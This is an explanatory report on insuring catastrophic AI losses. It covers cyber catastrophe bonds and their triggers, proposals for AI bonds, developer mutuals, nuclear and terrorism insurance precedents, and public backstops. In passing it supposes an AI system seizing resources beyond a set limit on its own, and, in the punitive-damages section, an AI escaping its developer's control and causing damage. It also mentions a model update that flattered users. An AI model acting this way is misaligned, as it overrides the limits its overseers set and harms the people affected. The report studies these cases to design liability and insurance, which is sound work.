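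Catastrophe bonds are expensive partly because each bond's principal is held in a trust and backs only one promise. Suppose a reinsurer promises $500 million against each of ten independent disasters, each with a 1% chance of happening in a year. The chance that two or more happen in the same year is about 0.43%, so $500 million of capital meets the 1-in-200-year standard for all ten promises. Ten bonds would need $5 billion in trust. Trout and colleagues attribute the high cost of catastrophe bonds, which make up only about 0.5% of the cyber market, to this full collateral. In return, the sponsor knows that the money exists, which would be valuable to an insurer with only weeks to make billions of dollars of triggered payments.

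The class A notes give a rough price for covering the provider event, because their expected loss of 0.82% is close to the event's 0.8% yearly chance. At a 7% spread, $5.5 billion of cover would cost $385 million a year, or $385,000 for each of the insurer's 1,000 policies. That is less than the $476,000 per policy when the insurer held the capital itself, but almost nine times the expected claims.

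### Assessed losses, industry losses and measurements

Catastrophe bonds use three main types of trigger.

| Trigger | What determines the payment | Examples | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed loss (indemnity) | The sponsor's own claims | Beazley's bonds | Follows the sponsor's actual loss | Slow, and investors depend on the sponsor's underwriting and records |
| Industry loss | An outside firm's estimate of insured losses across the market | Allianz's windstorm bond; a Swiss Re cyber bond | Investors needn't study the sponsor's policies | The sponsor may lose more or less than its usual share |
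| Parametric | A measurement, such as air pressure or outage length | Jamaica's hurricane bonds; Hannover Re's cloud outage bonds | Fast and hard to dispute | The greatest basis risk |

Hannover Re's Cumulus Re bonds are the closest existing model for a trigger based on AI outages. They protect the reinsurer against a long outage at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* describes three tiers of cloud regions in the United States and Europe, each with its own payout formula. An outage had to last more than 24 hours to trigger the first two bonds, according to Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)* (2026). The 2026 bond has a different waiting period, but its length isn't public. Its investors paid 93% of face value, so they earn about 7.5% if no qualifying outage occurs before the bond matures in April 2027.

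The Amazon outage of October 2025 tested this design. Parametrix told Artemis that services were disrupted to some degree for almost 15 hours but completely unavailable for only about 2.5 (*Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber*, 2025). Some customers may have been offline for more than 12 hours, long enough to trigger many ordinary cyber policies. CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million, and about 70,000 organizations were affected (Risk & Insurance, *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*, 2025). Parametrix's policies for individual companies paid out, but the bond did not.

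Hannover Re had designed the bond to cover only outages long and severe enough to cause heavy losses for many insurers. Still, an insured loss near the top of CyberCube's range would have exceeded half a billion dollars without triggering a payment.

### Cyber catastrophe bonds from 2023 to 2026

Beazley sponsored the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023. Artemis reported that this bond and two later private ones together gave Beazley $81.5 million of cover. The table lists later bond issues recorded by Artemis and the Geneva Association.

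| Date | Sponsor | Size | Trigger | Expected loss | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Beazley | $140 million | Assessed loss | 1.26% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Swiss Re | $50 million | Industry loss | – | – |
| March 2024 | Hannover Re | $13.75 million | Parametric | – | – |
| May 2024 | Beazley | $160 million | Assessed loss | 1.26% | 13.25% |
| September 2024 | Beazley | $210 million | Assessed loss | 0.93% | 10.5% |
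| March 2025 | Hannover Re | $20 million | Parametric | – | – |
| Late 2025 | Chubb | $150 million | Total losses over a year | – | – |
| December 2025 | Beazley | $300 million | Assessed loss | 0.82% to 2.05% | 7% to 10.5% |
| March 2026 | Hannover Re | $35 million | Parametric | – | – |

Chubb's bond adds up losses over a year, so it avoids disputes over what counts as one event, as the yearly cap described earlier does. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* gives the bond's multiple as 5.4, down from 6.7 for Chubb's 2024 bond. The rating agency AM Best had expected investors to charge more for yearly cover, other things being equal.

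AM Best counted $1.235 billion of cyber bonds in 144A, the market's main format, at the end of 2025. Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* (2026) puts the whole catastrophe bond market at $67.6 billion in late November 2026. A bond covering the example's $5.5 billion would be more than four times the size of the 144A cyber bond market but only about a twelfth of the whole catastrophe bond market.

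In September 2026, Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* reported Brittany Baker of CyberCube as saying that sponsors were offering fewer cyber bonds than investors wanted, because ordinary reinsurance had become cheap. The next large issue came only in November, when Beazley returned to seek at least $200 million (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). Baker expected AI to create demand for new types of bond in the future.

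Investors in cyber bonds probably bear some AI risk already. Artemis warns that advances in AI could expose these bonds to new and unexpected sources of loss. If criminals used AI agents to attack thousands of Beazley's customers, the resulting claims could count toward the bond's trigger like any others, so the bond would provide silent cover for AI risk. It wouldn't cover losses from a model's bad answers unless those answers led to claims under Beazley's cyber policies.

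### What AI Frontiers proposes

The bonds in AI Frontiers' proposal would cover extreme harms, such as an AI-run cyberattack that severely damages the power grid. The companies that build the most advanced models would sponsor the bonds. These companies already face lawsuits over suicides and psychosis, and they may want protection before courts settle how far their liability extends. Regulators could also require the cover for a license, as they require liability cover for nuclear plants.

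The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds a risk premium of four to six times that amount. A developer would therefore pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the principal each year. If Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each paid about $10 million, their $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

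The 2% is an assumption, since there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate it from. The pricing is plausible if investors treat AI like a familiar cyber risk. Measured the way bond markets do, the proposed multiple is 5 to 7, close to the 5.1 to 8.5 on Beazley's latest bond. But Beazley's earlier cyber bonds had multiples of 10 to 11. At 11, the developers would pay 22% a year, and their $50 million would buy only about $230 million of cover.

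Even $500 million is small for an extreme disaster. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost three times as much, and the provider event in the example would cost twelve times as much. A bond that paid only for harm the developer was liable for would also do little for the 600 customers in that example, because providers avoid such liability. An insurer or reinsurer with many policies exposed to one model would be a better sponsor for a bond covering their losses, much as Hannover Re sponsors bonds on cloud outages. AI Frontiers expects reinsurers to use the market too, but only after developers have established it.

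### The missing AI trigger

AI Frontiers discusses triggers based on court-awarded damages, measured technical events and total AI losses across the industry. Court awards would match liability closely but could take years, perhaps longer than the bond's term. One technical event AI Frontiers gives as an example is an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. Payment could be fast, but the developer's own logs might be the only evidence, and the event might harm nobody.

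None of the obvious triggers tracks losses well, even across a few cases. The table applies four hypothetical triggers to two real events described earlier and to the hypothetical model fault that cost 600 companies $6 billion over six weeks.

| Trigger | OpenAI's flattering update, 2025 | Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 2026 | Hypothetical $6 billion fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage longer than 24 hours | No payment | Pays if a single model's absence counts | No payment |
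| Provider rolls back or withdraws a model | Pays | Pays | Depends on how the provider fixes the fault |
| AI losses across the industry above $1 billion | Probably no payment | Probably no payment | Pays after someone has counted the losses |
| Court-awarded damages above $1 billion | No payment | No payment | May pay years later |

The rollback trigger pays for both milder events but may not pay for the expensive one. It also lets a developer that sponsors the bond control its own payout. A contract could exclude voluntary withdrawals, but then the developer would lose cover if it acted promptly to prevent further harm.

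The industry loss trigger performs best, but someone would have to decide which losses AI caused. Outside firms already estimate total insured losses from storms and cyber events, but AI losses are harder to isolate because many fall under silent cover. AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, for example by moving the money into escrow when a technical failure occurs and releasing it after a court confirms liability. This would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

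Most cyber bonds avoid the problem by basing payouts on the sponsor's own claims. According to *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m* (Artemis, 2026), only three of the 14 cyber bonds in Artemis's directory in March were parametric, all of them Hannover Re's. An AI insurer could similarly sponsor a bond that paid whenever its AI claims from one year passed an agreed total. The bond wouldn't need a new index, but the insurer would need enough AI policies to justify the bond's cost and a model of provider events that investors believed.

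### When AI shares fall too

Investors accept hurricane risk partly because a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the rest of their investments. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably also make AI shares fall sharply, as AI Frontiers acknowledges. Many investors already have a lot of money in those shares. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that leading AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release. Buying an AI catastrophe bond would therefore add to a risk that ordinary stock investors already carry.

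According to the proposal, investors can hedge by also betting against technology shares. Suppose a fund buys $10 million of AI bonds with a 12% coupon and expects AI shares to fall 40% in a disaster. It could sell $25 million of borrowed AI shares, planning to buy them back later. If the disaster came, the $10 million gain on the shares would offset the lost principal. But if the shares rose 10% in a normal year, the fund would lose $2.5 million on them, more than twice its $1.2 million coupon. Put options, which pay when a share falls below a set price, would limit that loss, but the fund would have to buy them.

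How well the hedge works also depends on the bond's trigger. Shares might fall on the day of a disaster and recover long before a court awarded enough damages to trigger the bond, and the fund might have closed its position by then. A fast parametric trigger would match the timing better, but shares could still crash without a disaster or barely react to one that met the trigger.

These problems would raise the cost of AI bonds, but a small market could still exist. Hedging all $500 million of the proposed bonds in this way would take $1.25 billion of short sales, which the market for large technology shares could absorb. The best buyers might be funds that already bet against AI, since the coupon would help pay for positions they would hold anyway. Pension funds that buy hurricane bonds to diversify would have much less reason to buy AI bonds.

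### What a bond's price reveals

The AI Frontiers proposal is meant to reward safer developers through pricing. Independent evaluators would rate each developer on a Catastrophic Risk Index, and the coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on the rating. A storm bond provides a recent precedent for encouraging prevention. *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze, 2025) reports that North Carolina's insurer of last resort sold a $600 million bond in 2025 that encouraged risk reduction before disasters, the first such bond to succeed after several failed attempts.

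But the reward would be tiny at the proposed size. If five developers shared $500 million of cover equally and the safest paid 10% while the riskiest paid 14%, the difference would be $4 million a year. AI Frontiers says that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. A surcharge would matter more if regulators required billions of dollars of cover, or if developers lost customers because of a poor rating.

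The proposal also treats the price as information about the chance of a disaster. But the price is the expected loss times the multiple that investors demand, and an outsider sees only the product. A 12% spread could mean an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 6, or an expected loss of 4% and a multiple of 3.

The multiple can change a lot even when the modeled risk barely does. Beazley paid 13.25% on notes with a modeled expected loss of 1.26% in May 2024, but 9% on notes with a modeled expected loss of 1.31% in December 2025. According to Artemis, AM Best suggested that investors were charging less for novelty, or that Beazley and Chubb had told investors more about the insurers' portfolios and models. Either could lower the price without any change in the chance of a cyber catastrophe.

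AI Frontiers argues that even a failed sale would be informative, because it would suggest that AI is riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also reject a bond because its trigger was vague or because they couldn't model the risk. Sponsors can also decide against issuing bonds for reasons unrelated to risk, as in most of 2026, when cheap reinsurance discouraged them from issuing cyber bonds.

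Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices can reveal much, because the product is complex and developers know far more than investors do. They conclude that bonds can't replace audits, safety standards and underwriting, since someone still has to assess the risk before the sale. AI Frontiers partly agrees, since its index depends on outside audits and public disclosure, but it also expects investors with money at stake to improve on the auditors' judgment. They could, but only if auditors can examine unreleased systems and investors can see enough of the results to disagree with the auditors.

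Comparing the prices of different developers' bonds could be more informative than any single price. Suppose two developers sold bonds with identical terms in the same week, at spreads of 10% and 14%. If investors demanded a spread of five times the expected loss on both, the implied expected losses would be 2% and 2.8%. This comparison works only if each bond pays out for its own developer's disasters, which again requires proving whose model caused the harm. An industry-wide trigger avoids that dispute, but it gives every developer's bond the same chance of paying out, so investors would have no reason to charge a careless developer more than a careful one.

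## Industry mutuals and government backstops for catastrophic AI losses

The bonds that AI Frontiers proposes would initially provide at most $500 million of cover. Trout and colleagues consider an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage, 200 times that amount. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that the $100 billion figure is a scenario, not a forecast. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion for a real event, a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider.

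### How $100 billion compares with insurers' capital

The table compares these losses with what insurers have paid and could pay. The OpenAI figure comes from CSIS. The disaster figures come from Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* and Verisk's *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*. Reinsurance News reported the higher capital figure, which is Aon's. The lower one is a narrower count from Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report Results for Half Year 2026* (2026).

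| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Highest limits on AI policies, per customer | $25 million to $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported insurance cover | About $300 million |
| Insured losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001 (in 2001 dollars) | $32.5 billion |
| Insured losses from the 2025 California wildfires | $40 billion |
| AI catastrophe scenario, direct damage only | $100 billion |
| Insured losses from natural catastrophes, yearly average for 2015–2024 | $127 billion |
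| Modeled 1-in-250-year insured losses from natural catastrophes | $606 billion |
| Global reinsurance capital, mid-2026 | $688 billion to $800 billion |

By Aon's count, a $100 billion loss would equal an eighth of reinsurers' capital, so the industry could in principle pay it. But reinsurers already hold that capital against hurricanes, earthquakes and other risks, and they have committed very little of it to AI. The highest limit on the market is $50 million, and few customers buy that much coverage. Even if all 600 customers in the earlier example had it, insurers would owe at most $30 billion.

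Compensation can support the families of people killed in an AI disaster, but it can't bring anyone back. If the disaster ended humanity, nobody would be left to pay claims or receive them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that governments, like companies, could not compensate for such a loss. Insurance is useful against extinction only if it makes extinction less likely.

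### Six structures and the order in which they may form

Leung and colleagues compare six ways to deal with the failure of a shared foundation model and ask which tests of insurability each would help to meet.

| Expected order | Structure | What it relaxes | What would trigger it | Moral hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indemnities from model providers | Uncertainty about the cost of defending some claims | A claim under the provider's contract terms | Low |
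| 2 | Use of several providers, with contractual promises | Lack of independence | An outage report, a breach of service terms or a failed backup test | Low if the backup really works |
| 3 | Mutual or other member-owned insurer | Unaffordable premiums | Members' claims that fit an agreed list of AI incidents | Moderate |
| 4 | Reinsurance pool | Lack of independence; unaffordable premiums | Total claims from one named provider incident | Moderate |
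| 5 | Catastrophe bond | Insurers' limited capacity for extreme losses | An outage, rollback, suspension or total of claims | Low, but with high basis risk |
| 6 | Government backstop | Unaffordable premiums for extreme losses | Official certification and insured losses above a threshold | Highest |

Leung and colleagues rank the structures by the order in which they expect them to appear, not by merit. The first two already exist because companies can write them into ordinary contracts, but neither would cover much of a $100 billion loss. The backstop comes last because no AI event has yet forced a government to act.

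A reinsurance pool probably doesn't solve the problem of correlated losses, because policies that depend on the same model still do so after they are pooled. A pool can, however, give insurers more time to recover from a loss. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers American reactor owners' liability, can spread a very large loss over many future years of premiums because it has no competitor to undercut it.

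### A mutual owned by AI developers

A mutual is an insurer that is owned by its policyholders and returns any surplus to them. Leung and colleagues expect the first ones to form in industries whose members use AI in similar ways, such as a group of hospitals. Trout and colleagues propose one for the companies that build the most advanced models.

The precedent for an AI industry mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which American nuclear utilities own. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that a plant's owner might be unable to pay for the cleanup. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, and only NEIL sells this cover, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

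NEIL's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and circulates lessons from mishaps. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Members of an industry mutual police one another because they pay for one another's accidents. If five developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, one company's carelessness would cost each of the other four $400 million. They would have reason to inspect its work, and they would have the expertise to judge it, which an ordinary insurer often lacks. But the careless company would pay only $400 million for its own accident instead of $2 billion, so it would have less reason to be careful. The mutual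 makes accidents less likely only if the inspections more than offset that weaker incentive.

Trout's 2025 article finds that nearly all the prominent cases of insurers successfully regulating their customers involve mutuals. Ownership may not fully explain this, since American Nuclear Insurers belongs to ordinary insurance companies yet employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges that correlate with the NRC's safety reports. Both nuclear insurers specialize in one industry, have customers who must buy insurance, and work alongside a public regulator, which the institute could call on when its own warnings failed.

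NEIL insures its members' own property, whereas a developers' mutual would mainly cover harm to other people, so its costs would depend on how courts assign liability. Where a company is liable only for negligence, courts tend to compare its conduct with common practice in the industry. A mutual that insured the whole industry could then keep claims down by keeping standards low. Trout proposes strict liability for certain catastrophic harms, which would make a developer pay even if it had been as careful as other developers.

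Trout doesn't expect developers to form a mutual unprompted. He proposes that governments require a few of them to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance each against specified catastrophes, and forbid them to use a captive, an insurer that a company owns to insure itself. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects almost nobody to sell cover above roughly $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual, or the government could force insurers to cover them through a joint pool at a higher price. Trout's employer, AIUC, could gain from such a requirement.

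### Too few members with too much in common

Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance every year of causing a $2 billion loss. Alone, each needs about $2 billion of capital to meet the 1-in-200-year standard, or $10 billion in total. If their losses are independent, the chance of two or more losses in one year is about 0.1%, so even a mutual this small would cut the total capital needed to $2 billion.

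Now suppose that 0.6 percentage points of each developer's risk come from a weakness common to all five models, such as an attack that works on every one. The chance that all five cause losses in the same year is 0.6%, and the mutual needs the full $10 billion, as much as the developers would need in total without pooling.

No one knows which case is closer to the truth. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that work on many models, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A disaster could also, for instance, make customers stop trusting AI agents in general, which would cut every member's revenue just when the mutual asked them for more money. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to work with reinsurers, as NEIL does, but don't expect reinsurers to supply most of the capacity. A developers' mutual therefore has more promise for preventing disasters than for paying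 for the largest ones.

### The three layers of the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what reactor owners owe to the public and arranges the money in layers. The NRC gives these figures:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
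| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | All reactor owners, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge on the second | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor, or $750 million |
| Third | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

If an accident caused $10 billion of covered damage, private insurers would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor, even if their reactors weren't involved. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these payments "retrospective premiums" because owners owe them only after an accident. Unlike a catastrophe bond, this arrangement doesn't require anyone to set aside $15 billion in advance.

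A $20 billion accident would exhaust the first two layers and the surcharge, leaving about $3.7 billion in losses uncovered. Trout and colleagues write that the government covers the third layer, and CSIS says it "stands behind both" private layers. The NRC describes a weaker promise, in which Congress will determine whether more relief is needed. The act is a good model for making an industry pay before taxpayers do, but it doesn't guarantee victims the last $3.7 billion.

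The upper layers are untested. Three Mile Island cost the insurance pools about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the private cover then available. The first layer did work quickly, with adjusters advancing living expenses to evacuated families.

The Price-Anderson Act also avoids silent cover. Because nuclear claims fall under the act, every other American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents. An equally broad exclusion for AI would remove cover for a tool used in nearly every office, so lawmakers would have to limit the exclusion to a narrow class of catastrophes.

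CSIS describes an AI version of the nuclear insurance scheme, taken from Trout and colleagues, with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry layer in the low tens of billions. If that layer were $20 billion and five developers funded it equally, each would owe up to $4 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor in the nuclear scheme. After a $100 billion disaster, the government would still face the remaining $79.5 billion.

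CSIS also sees a limit to the nuclear analogy. About a hundred commercial reactors operate in known places under one federal regulator, and an accident happens at one of them. Foundation models run inside millions of business processes, and one defect could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Trout, in his paper on the nuclear precedent, would address this by making the developer alone liable for catastrophic harm, up to a cap. Liability would then fall on a few companies, however many customers the failure affected. Developers have so far refused open-ended liability for what others build on their models, but a cap might make liability more acceptable to them.

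### The terrorism program after September 11

Before the 2001 attacks, American insurers usually covered terrorism under commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterward they excluded it or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout's 2025 article. Banks required insurance that borrowers could no longer buy, and major construction projects stopped.

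Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. Under the Act, commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, though customers needn't buy it, and the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses after an attack (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). The program has never paid a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026).

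The federal terrorism insurance backstop remains popular in Congress. The Senate passed an extension by unanimous consent on September 28, 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House approved one on December 8 and sent it to the president (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). The program already covers cyberattacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, so it might cover an attack on a power grid by terrorists using AI agents, but it would not cover losses from a model provider's faulty update, however large.

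### The case for a public backstop

The government already bears the risk of an AI catastrophe, even without a formal agreement. As Trout argues in his 2024 paper on government insurance, no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry fail. Developers can therefore expect some help, which gives them less reason to be careful. Before a disaster, a formal program lets the government set conditions and charge for its help.

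Trout and colleagues also argue that a backstop agreed in advance would give insurers a reason to stay in the market after a first catastrophic loss. They put the losses from September 11 at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which $56 billion was loss of life and property. They attribute most of the rest to fear, and think insurers' retreat made it worse. An AI catastrophe could similarly lead insurers to exclude AI all at once, and companies that can't get cover might stop using AI. A backstop could also draw in private capital, as they believe Price-Anderson did, because an insurer can more easily offer $500 million of cover when it knows someone else will cover the next $20 billion.

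Trout and colleagues suggest that the government charge premiums and set security and transparency requirements in return for a backstop. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, which no private evaluator could produce.

CSIS adds that a backstop costs nothing if the optimists are right and no catastrophe comes. The government would pay no claims in that case, but a free backstop would still be valuable to the companies it protects and could change how they behave.

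### Subsidy, incentives and timing

Trout and colleagues criticize the terrorism program as a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear arrangement, in which the government charged fees and made a small net gain.

Those fees were also flawed. In his paper on government insurance, Trout explains that they were a plant's maximum power output times a fixed number, so operators didn't pay less for being careful. He proposes a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and on risk estimates from a yearly survey of independent experts and developers.

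The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose respondents expect 20% of the others to put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in 1,000, but 35% do. Everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. If most people answer honestly, each person earns the most by answering honestly too. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

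However, the method rewards sincere opinions, and experts' sincere opinions can be wrong. If a disaster could cost the public layer $80 billion, a yearly probability of 0.1% implies total fees of $80 million, while 1% implies $800 million. Records of past disasters can't settle which probability is right. In a 2025 article, Trout responds to similar doubts about insurers' pricing by arguing that even a crude premium has some effect. A premium based on the scale of a company's operations won't make the company more careful, but it makes risky growth more expensive.

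The usual remedy for weaker incentives is to have private layers pay first. With $20.5 billion of private money ahead of the government's, developers would still lose a great deal in a disaster, but once that money ran out, further harm would cost them nothing under the program. Trout's paper on the nuclear precedent suggests that raising a liability cap much above $200 billion would not lead to more care. By that reasoning, a cap near $20 billion could leave a large gap in incentives, although no cap can make a company pay more than it is worth.

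The third objection is that any program designed now would be premature. CSIS accepts much of this and warns that a backstop authorized before loss data exist is "authorized in the dark". It therefore puts the backstop in a sequence of four proposals:

- An incident database, with anonymous voluntary reports of routine failures and mandatory reports of severe ones
- A working group of state and federal officials to review AI exclusions and map which losses companies can't insure
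- A layered federal backstop, prepared now but introduced in stages
- Licensed independent organizations to verify how safely companies use AI

The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea behind the last proposal, funded the CSIS paper.

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, quoted by CSIS, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because older policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber risk. The cyber precedent is reassuring about ordinary losses, but it is weaker evidence about a $100 billion loss because cyber insurers have never had to pay anything close to that.

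Waiting for data has a similar weakness. A database will fill with everyday failures, such as invented refund policies and leaked records, which help insurers price that kind of failure but reveal little about the chance of a catastrophe. It makes more sense to settle the definitions and the order of payment early, and to set the amounts once the database and the map of uninsured losses show how much private insurers can cover.

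No bill to create an American AI backstop appears to have been introduced by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that two members of Congress released in June, would make large developers hire licensed verifiers, but as CSIS describes it, the draft contains no fund for losses. In China, by contrast, four government bodies issued guidelines in March for insuring priority technologies, including AI, that call for a national system of risk reserves.

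### Punitive damages for near misses

In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed another way to make developers pay for harm that nobody could compensate afterward. As Trout's paper on government insurance summarizes it, courts would add punitive damages when an AI system caused a smaller harm of a kind associated with uninsurable risks.

Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage before engineers stop it. Expert witnesses persuade the jury that such an escape had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so the developer would pay that plus the $10 million in actual damage, or $110 million. Developers that anticipate such judgments have a reason to prevent such escapes and the catastrophes they could cause.

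Trout raises four objections. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms that reliably indicate uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Juries would make rough, inconsistent estimates, and in the example a jury that put the probability at one in 1,000 would award $1 billion instead of $100 million. Finally, developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to build safer systems.

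The complaint about rough estimates also applies to Trout's fee, which relies on a survey to estimate the same probabilities. A court setting Weil's damages at least has a real failure to examine. But the fee is due before anything goes wrong, whereas a developer whose first serious failure is the catastrophe itself would never pay Weil's damages. Those damages could also make liability harder to insure. Trout and colleagues, including Weil, note that limiting punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, but acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether insurability matters more than punitive damages.

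### What would open the public layer

A backstop needs a trigger, even if it then pays assessed losses. CSIS wants the law to define in advance what kind of foundation model failure counts, how large the total loss must be, and which authority certifies both. It cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The policies excluded acts of war, and the parties were still arguing over whether that exclusion applied when they settled in January 2024.

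The terrorism program combines a government decision with loss thresholds. The Casualty Actuarial Society reports that the Treasury secretary can certify an attack only if insured losses reach $5 million, and that the program has a separate trigger of $200 million. The House's original 2026 bill would also give the Treasury 30 days to announce that it was considering an event and 90 more to decide.

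Trout proposes a legal category of "Critical AI Occurrences". The criteria might include a monetary threshold, a specific technical failure, the involvement of certain weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. The category also includes events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. A public layer would have nothing to pay for these near misses, but certifying them could help a court that wanted to award the damages Weil proposes.

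Neither an event nor a loss total works well as the only trigger, for the same reasons as with catastrophe bonds. Leung and colleagues suggest requiring both. The public layer then pays nothing after mild events, and only losses from one identified failure count toward the total.

The payment rule also affects how much money depends on crossing the threshold. Suppose the threshold is $20 billion and insured losses are $20.1 billion. If the government pays only the excess, it owes $100 million, and a small error in the loss total changes the payment little. If it pays half of all losses once they cross the threshold, it owes about $10 billion, and insurers have a strong incentive to find another $200 million of claims whenever the total falls just short.

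Certifying an AI incident is harder than certifying an act of terrorism. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident, and the provider may hold the only records that could settle them. The Treasury secretary might be reluctant to certify an incident because the Treasury would pay. In a case like the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026, the secretary would also have to decide whether the government's own order was the event. One solution is to divide the work. A firm that already estimates catastrophe losses could count the claims, a technical agency with a legal right to the provider's logs could determine the cause, and the secretary could have a fixed time to accept or reject their findings.

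A measured trigger could also speed up part of the payment. Once the technical agency confirmed the event, each insured company that used the failed model could receive an advance of perhaps 5% of its policy limit, which its insurer would later deduct from the assessed claim. A company with a $10 million limit would have $500,000 within days. If the trigger were wrong, only the advance would be at risk.
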